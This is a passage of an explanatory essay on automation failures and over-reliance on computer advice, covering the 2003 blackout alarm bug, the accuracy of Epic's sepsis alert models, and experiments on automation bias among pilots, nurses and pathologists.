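The alarm software was part of XA/21, a General Electric product. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), based on interviews with the manufacturer and others, explains the fault as a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which two processes reach the same data. Programmers normally prevent this by letting only one process write to a shared data structure at a time, but a coding mistake let two write at once, which corrupted the data. The alarm program then went into an infinite loop. It kept running but never finished handling the current alarm, so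 it never reached the next one.

The fault was hard to find because it occurred only when the two processes collided within a few milliseconds. Engineers searched about a million lines of code and reproduced the failure only by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms. They identified the bug about eight weeks after the blackout.

Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, said that the software had run for more than three million hours at customers' sites without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have revealed it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on building robust software. Neumann may be right about the industry, but Unum's figure strongly suggests that ordinary testing would have missed this error. It also supports checking the alarm software while it runs,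 because such a check can catch a stall whatever the cause.

### Why the backup failed too

While the alarm program was stuck in a loop, new readings overflowed the memory set aside for them. The server failed 27 minutes after the last valid alarm, probably because of this stall, a related backlog of data for remote terminals, or both. As designed, all its programs moved to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled after the move. The backup failed 13 minutes after the first server.

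A backup server protects against a broken machine, but not against a fault in the program it takes over. In this case, the transfer meant to restore the alarms carried the fault to the backup server.

With both servers down, the operators' screens could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid measurement, so the charts showed flat lines while the real values were changing. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

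The computers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff when remote terminals failed, and again when each server failed, but the staff did not tell the operators. After the staff restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running. They concluded that they had fixed the problem and did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in.

When an operator finally reported the problem at 15:42, the staff discussed a full restart of the system. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. That evening, GE and FirstEnergy worked out that only a full restart would have brought the alarms back.

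### The telephone calls

People outside the control room repeatedly told the operators that something was wrong. At 14:32, American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called to ask about its brief disconnection five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment, and the operator answered that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. AEP then began to treat its own reading as a "fluke".

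From 15:35 the calls came faster. Two power plants reported electrical disturbances, and a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania asked whether something had happened. The operator at one of the plants, the Perry nuclear station, said he knew "something ain't right". An operator in the control room thought it must be "somebody else's problem", since his own displays showed no sign of trouble. A tree-trimming crew saw one of the lines hit a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator found power flowing normally on the line they named. As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff thought AEP must have lost major equipment.

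The operators gave too much weight to the absence of alarms and too little to what callers told them, which fits the definition of automation bias. AEP's report was good evidence because it came from separate equipment on the same line. FirstEnergy's staff also knew that the alarm software had failed before, although not in this way. They could easily have checked the state of the switches on their own displays, but they did so only after AEP reported that the line was out for good.

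Even so, the operators may have been reasonable to dismiss any single call, though several calls together should have changed their minds. Suppose, using invented figures, that on 1 afternoon in 1,000 a line fails while the alarms are dead, and that on 1 afternoon in 100 an outsider wrongly reports a failure. After one call, a mistaken caller is ten times as likely as dead alarms. If a second, unconnected caller also reports trouble, the chance that both are mistaken is 1 in 10,000, so dead alarms are now ten times as likely as two mistaken callers.

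FirstEnergy's control room was badly arranged for this kind of reasoning. The operators rarely told each other about the calls. One of them worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a handwritten log instead of using a shared electronic one. The room also had no wall map of the grid, which might have helped them notice a failed line.

### Why the regional coordinator did not notice

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, was supposed to catch what FirstEnergy missed. It used a program called a state estimator, which combines measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate the voltage and power flow everywhere. A second program then simulates the loss of each important line or generator to show which failure would overload the rest.

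The state estimator works only if its model correctly shows which lines are in service. At 12:15 it gave a bad result because the model still included an Indiana line that was out. An analyst switched off the program's automatic five-minute runs, corrected the model and got a good result by 13:00. He then went to lunch, having forgotten to switch the automatic runs back on.

Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the program failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had gone out of service at 14:02 after hitting a tree, and the model did not include that outage either. A MISO operator mistakenly said the line was in service, and nobody called the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, to check until about 15:29. MISO got a full simulation at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third line, and the tools returned to normal automatic operation by 16:04, two minutes before the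 cascade.

MISO's alarms for the first failure showed that switches had opened at 15:05, but an operator would have had to look up which line those switches belonged to. MISO discovered the loss of the line only when it reviewed its records that evening.

MISO's failure and FirstEnergy's had different causes, but their overlap was only partly bad luck. A state estimator tends to fail when the real network has changed and the model has not, so unexpected line failures can disable it just when operators need it most. MISO also regarded its tools as still under development, which makes it less surprising that some lines had no automatic link to the model.

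### Would working alarms have prevented the blackout?

GE Energy (2004) took "strong exception" to claims that its software had caused the blackout. The continent's grid reliability organisation, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), also played down the software's role. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation, and likewise rejects blaming a tree for touching a line.

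The alarm failure mattered because it kept the operators from acting while they still had time. Under the reliability rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes after a line failed at 15:05 to get its grid back to where it could withstand another failure. The Task Force calculated that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 15:46 the operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, and even that might have been too late.

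Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators a chance to prevent the blackout, but they might well not have used it. The company did not routinely simulate the loss of further lines, and had not done so after the Eastlake unit shut down. Its operators had no simulator training and had never dealt with a major disturbance. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet the company never declared an emergency or cut off any load.

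### Monitors that watch the alarm system

GE sent a correction to more than 100 utilities. FirstEnergy had already decided to replace XA/21 when it was ordered to do so and to install all the necessary fixes in the meantime, according to ADTmag's *Don't shoot the developer* (2004). A FirstEnergy spokesman told CRN that the company had applied the fixes and moved up the replacement (*Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*).

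These steps dealt with only one bug in one product, and a general rule took much longer. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) shows that its engineers were still revising a draft more than 12 years after the blackout, and the requirements would take effect only 18 months after regulators approved them. The resulting standard, *TOP-010-1*, requires grid operators to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control room staff when the alarm processor fails. A companion NERC standard requires the same of regional coordinators such as MISO. A later version, *TOP-010-1(i)*, keeps the requirement and accepts logs, printouts or system specifications as evidence of compliance.

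The monitor can be a separate system or part of the main one. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. In a typical design, the alarm program sends a signal every few seconds, and the monitor raises its own alert if the signal stops. The rationale also says that a stalled alarm processor should not cause the monitor to fail. FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program apparently caused two servers to fail.

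The rule addresses one of the problems of 2003 well, because it requires that the notice go to the operators and not only to the computer staff. How much a monitor can detect depends on what it checks. At 15:08 FirstEnergy's diagnostics correctly showed that the alarm program was running, but not whether it was handling alarms. A heartbeat signal from another part of the server would have been just as misleading. The signal has to come from the loop that handles alarms. A better method is for the monitor to send a harmless test alarm and check that it reaches the operators' screens.

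Control systems still fail fairly often. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 significant failures of energy management systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 was downward. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or power to customers. Software was the largest cause over the five years, and the average failure lasted 77 minutes, close to the 88 minutes between FirstEnergy's last valid alarm and the operator's report.

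These counts leave out short failures. WECC's *What is Event Analysis?*, from the body that oversees reliability in the western grid, sets the threshold at 30 minutes and includes only failures that affect operating decisions. The length of an outage also does not show how long the operators took to notice it, which mattered most in 2003. The record since then is encouraging, but a control room can usually lose its alarms without consequence, because lines seldom fail at the same time.

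MISO's problem also persists. Failures of state estimators and the simulations that depend on them rose from 6 in 2023 to 10 in 2024. NERC attributes them mainly to companies' models of the grid beyond their own borders, and has urged companies to tell their neighbours well before adding or removing equipment.

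## Hospital sepsis alerts that miss patients and overload staff

Many US hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk looks high. The same program can fail to warn nurses of real cases, as happened to the operators in Ohio, and also give them false alarms, as happened to the officers at NORAD. In a 2021 study, the best-known of these programs missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, although it flagged nearly one patient in five.

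Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as fever and confusion have many other causes, so doctors can easily miss sepsis or treat patients who do not have it.

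### How a patient record becomes an alert

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software more than half of US hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The first version used logistic regression, which in its basic form works like this:

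z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an item from the patient's record, such as a temperature or an order for antibiotics, and each b is a weight that the developers estimated from past patients. The second line turns the total into a score between 0 and 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

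### The 2021 study and one nurse's shift

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The score reached the threshold in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis. The model therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

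Many of those 843 patients were already getting treatment. Only 183 had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so about one in 38 flagged stays gave staff a chance to help a patient they had been slow to treat.

These figures are for whole hospital stays, so the burden on one shift depends on staffing. Suppose a nurse looks after five patients at a time and each patient stays four days, or eight 12-hour shifts. The nurse would see a newly flagged patient about once every nine shifts and a correctly flagged one about once every 73 shifts, or roughly six months of full-time work. In that time, the nurse would also look after two patients whose sepsis the model missed.

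A rapid-response nurse covering 400 patients would have about nine newly flagged patients in a shift, one of them correctly flagged. If each check took 15 minutes, checking all nine would take more than two hours. Repeat alerts would add to that time, because the software keeps recalculating the score.

Staff could learn almost nothing from the absence of an alert. About 5.4% of the patients the model never flagged had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

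Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid-response team that wanted to "cast a wide net", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It said hospitals should tune the model before use, and a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses better. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying its customers could see the full formula.

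A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the model's poor AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

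Part of this gap came from a disagreement about what to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and used the time clinicians intervened as its onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though its analysis was not wrong.

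### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly to alerts, or to ignore them, after many have proved false or useless. It can begin as reasonable learning. A nurse who has checked seven flagged patients and found no sepsis has good reason to see a patient who is visibly getting worse before checking the eighth. But dismissing alerts can become a habit, and the nurse may then dismiss one that would have looked convincing on inspection.

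The 2021 study is weak evidence for this second step because it assessed the burden by comparing ways of sending alerts, not by timing how quickly staff responded to them. There is better evidence from Duke University that hospitals take the problem seriously. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* explains that, after experience with an earlier tool, the team designing Duke's Sepsis Watch system doubted that "alert-fatigued frontline staff" should receive the alerts and sent them to rapid-response nurses instead.

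Sending alerts to a few specialists lets them learn what a correct alert looks like, although it does not make the alerts more accurate. The Michigan arithmetic shows why, since a specialist sees a correct alert every shift while a ward nurse sees two a year, which is too few to learn from.

### Label leakage

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record and raise the model's score, which triggers an alert at 2.15 p.m. At 4 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis almost two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected it before the alert. This is label leakage, in which a model appears to predict an outcome because its data already contain signs that someone has recognised it.

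The first Epic model was prone to this because antibiotics were one of its inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff and varied how late in the stay the cutoff fell.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
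|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of testing or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other. Records contain less information early in a stay, which may explain some of the fall in the model's accuracy. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so the model had many chances to learn from their orders. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) that some of the data probably encode "clinician suspicion".

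Label leakage can also make doctors too confident. A doctor who suspects sepsis and then sees an alert may take it as a second opinion, but if the score rose because of the doctor's own order, the alert is not independent evidence of sepsis.

Epic answered that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. This does not contradict the finding, since an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act sooner. But Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that patients did better with Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. The researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may have recorded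 more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody's treatment improved.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that combines many small decision trees and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Andrew Wong, the lead author of the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that the new version outperformed the original at all four. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England, recording scores for 198,494 encounters without showing them to staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested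 it without local retraining at three hospitals around Boston.

| Study | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, retrained | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, retrained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not retrained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

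The studies used different patients and definitions of sepsis, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the new version detects far more cases with a similar proportion of false alarms. Most alerts are still false because sepsis is uncommon, occurring in only 2.9% of encounters at Mass General Brigham.

The new version also seems to reflect more than what doctors already suspect, although it still uses medication records. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for assessing suspected sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

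Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Another measure, which gives more weight to how many alerts are correct, improved. The drop still deserves attention because lactate was the most common first step in the earlier Michigan data.

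None of these tests can show whether the model finds patients whom doctors would have missed altogether. The researchers' main definition of sepsis requires clinicians to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a correct alert for a patient whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated would count as a false alarm.

Counting flagged patients also understates the work that alerts create. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, instead of using one score per patient. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per correct one rose from 6 to 24.

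Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a period after the first, and simulated an eight-hour gap. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same gap, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms often silenced later, correct ones. The 0.53 may understate how useful the alerts are, because staff who saw the first alert might already be watching the patient. But a hospital that silences alerts to reduce fatigue should check how many correct ones it loses.

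Critics and Epic now often argue about different versions of the sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies of the model and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's objection that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and the 2026 results support that objection. The original version still matters because more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, while 95 were using the new one.

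Epic's separate model for children did badly in another recent study, which covered 166,943 emergency visits in New York. According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, it caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. TechTarget adds that 99% of children without an alert were not septic, so clinicians can be nearly certain that such a child does not have sepsis. But that figure is not evidence that the model works, because about 99.9% of all the children had no sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis, and that children at an Atlanta hospital received fluids faster after it adopted the model.

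### Do patients do better?

A model can rank patients well by sepsis risk without helping any of them. For patients to benefit, the alert has to reach someone who does not already suspect sepsis, that person has to act on it, and the action has to help more patients than unnecessary treatment harms. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, therefore argue that researchers should test the model together with the working routine around it. Few researchers do this, and *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured patient outcomes.

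The best-known favourable result comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That was a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

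All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slower ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may have responded fastest on well-staffed wards or to patients with clear symptoms, and those patients might have done better anyway. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), which covers the US medical regulator's clearance of TREWS, repeats the university's claim that the system "has reduced deaths by nearly 20%". That claim is too strong if it rests on the five-hospital study.

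*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced an alert for nurses. Deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. But the study ran from 2021 to 2023, when the pandemic was also changing hospital care.

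Randomised trials avoid these problems, and so far their clearest results concern the speed of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two:

- In an emergency department trial with 598 sepsis patients, a warning in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, 24.1 days instead of 22.5.
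- In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the typical wait fell by only four minutes.

If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, saving 42 minutes would lower it by about 3%, far too little for a trial of this size to detect. By the same rule, the 18.7% difference in the TREWS study would require treatment about five hours earlier. Either faster treatment helps much more than the rule predicts, or much of that difference came from something else.

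## Experiments in which people receive wrong computer advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong computer advice, because researchers know when the computer is wrong and can count both the people who follow it and those who don't. Accident reports don't provide this rate because they leave out people who rightly ignored the advice, such as a nurse who dismisses a false sepsis alert. Researchers can also give the same task to people without the computer, which shows how many errors the advice caused.

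### The first measurements

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students who had a computer aid with students who did not. Eighty students each spent about an hour on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. For half the students, an aid announced these events and told them what to do.

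The students' computer aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It gave no message for six others, and for the remaining six its instruction contradicted the gauges or map, which the students knew were always right. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the average scores.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
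| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 resisted | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the computer aid missed 41% of the events that the computer failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. The aided students also followed 65% of the computer's wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

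Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better than those without it. According to the abstract, the students without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aided students averaged 88.7, almost exactly what they would have scored by obeying the aid every time.

In the table, the aided students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event the aid got right and lost about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about a fifth of events. This rough estimate treats all errors as equally serious, which they would not be in a real cockpit.

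The students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so unquestioning trust in the aid does not explain their errors. Those who made more commission errors were more likely to say that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

The results also give little support to the idea that people use an imperfect aid to save attention for other work. The aided students followed the moving target no better than the others and found the task just as difficult.

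Professional pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who had a few minutes' practice and faced no consequences for being wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough evidence and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

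Shutting down the engine may have been more reasonable than it looks, because an aircraft can fly with one engine off and a real fire could destroy the plane. But the pilots' own answers count against this defence. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who studied pilots in automated cockpits, also found that the pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, much as the crew of the Vincennes remembered a descending aircraft.

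### Advice that displaces what people know

Nurses can check a wrong prediction against their own knowledge, whereas a student who knows little about flying may follow an aid for lack of anything better. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

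Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53–67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Good performance meant more concern for patients heading for an emergency and less for those who were not. If the score was the difference in concern between the two groups, a loss of 100% means participants could no longer tell the groups apart, and a larger loss means they were more concerned about the patients who were not heading for an emergency.

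Some of the cases that the algorithm got badly wrong were easy for nurses working without it, so the wrong predictions misled participants on cases they had the knowledge to judge. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the notes made little difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Further analysis by Morey and colleagues suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were wrong. The researchers do not blame laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI.

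The large losses come from the most misleading predictions, so they do not show that the aid was harmful overall. If we take the midpoint of each range, the benefits and losses of an aid that was always either at its best or at its worst would cancel out if it was misleading about 36% of the time. Morey and colleagues object to this kind of averaging because frequent small benefits can hide a rare catastrophe, which is a good objection if a single error can kill a patient. But a hospital would still need to know how often its algorithm fails this badly, and an experiment with ten cases cannot measure that. The participants were also mostly undergraduates, and they could not examine the patient as a nurse on a ward could.

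*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment in which experienced specialists also gave way to wrong advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone the first time, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates in view. The researchers took these estimates, errors included, from a real cell detector, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. They counted an expert's estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for one type of DNA test.

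In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold along with the AI. In 29 others, correct advice fixed an expert's mistake. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it also reduced the experts' average error. When they had no time limit, that error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. An estimate can become more accurate without crossing the threshold, so the average error can fall even when more threshold-based decisions are wrong.

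The chance that an expert will follow wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because that figure is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which the AI was right. But no group repeated the task without AI, and experts often disagree about tumour-cell percentages, so some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the threshold anyway.

The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen. The experts gave nearly as much weight to the AI's estimate (0.44) as to their own earlier one (0.55). An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up a little below 30%. This can be sensible, since the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. But the AI's estimates still influenced the experts, although less strongly, when those estimates were less accurate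 than the experts' own.

### Whether it matters that the adviser is a computer

People may defer to any adviser, not just computers. The aircraft-recognition experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* tested this by attributing some of the advice to a human analyst. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

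Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser, an AI or a human, either had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

Neither the cadets nor the public changed their answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The cadets changed theirs nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both. So at least some of what researchers call automation bias may be deference to advice in general. But both advisers were only labels on a screen, whereas an operator can question a real colleague.

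The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would switch to a wrong AI answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are about half as large because they include rounds with correct advice.

The researchers suggest that military education made the difference, but the evidence for this is weak. The public could barely do the task, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 77% for the cadets. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality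 and knowledge of AI, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

### Time pressure, workload and the effort of checking

A simple model explains why several conditions might lead people to follow wrong advice. Checking the advice is worthwhile if

chance that the advice is wrong × harm from following it > cost of checking

People have less to gain from checking the advice of a highly accurate aid, which fits the finding that they make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids. Checking is also a greater burden when the workload is heavy, the deadline is short or the check itself is laborious.

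The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. The link with attitudes is weaker evidence of a cause, because researchers can randomly assign extra work but not opinions of AI.

Workload seems to matter, but *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research that found automation bias even in people doing a single task, and suggests that the difficulty of checking the output may be enough to cause it. In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a second person watch the same instruments made no significant difference to either type of error, though that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Of the remedies she tried, only training about the errors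 themselves reduced commission errors.

The pathologists judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. The time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, which happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 widely scattered estimates in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

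There is better evidence that the countdown made the pathologists rely more on the AI overall. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. In earlier studies, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that time pressure made people rely more on automation, whereas Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied on it less when time was critical.

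The design of the task may explain the conflict. A deadline leaves people less time to check advice, but also less time to read it and reconsider a first judgement. They might then accept the computer's answer if that is quickest, and ignore it if they have already made up their minds. A countdown for each image also differs from the pressure in a hospital laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

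The effort of checking cannot explain every result. The nurses had the patients' vital signs and laboratory results on the same screen as the prediction, yet they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. The prediction may have changed how they interpreted those data.

### Experience helps with some errors

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The researchers divided them into four groups by experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 on the same scale with each step up. Only two pathologists were in the lowest group, so the result is weak evidence about beginners. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates also tended to rely less on the AI, while those who were most confident with its help relied on it more.

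Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) found that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision-support system disagreed with them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that, among radiologists reading mammograms, the least experienced were the most likely to follow wrong advice, but wrong advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Mosier and colleagues even found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

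These findings may be compatible, because experience could reduce one kind of error and increase the other. A radiologist who has read thousands of images has a strong opinion of her own, so she should be less likely to commit a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. Pilots who have flown thousands of hours with a dependable warning system have learned that they are nearly always safe when it gives no warning, which could increase omission errors, where they miss a problem the system failed to flag. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

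### Rejecting good advice

Relying less on a computer helps only when the computer is wrong. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, but it may attract less attention because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

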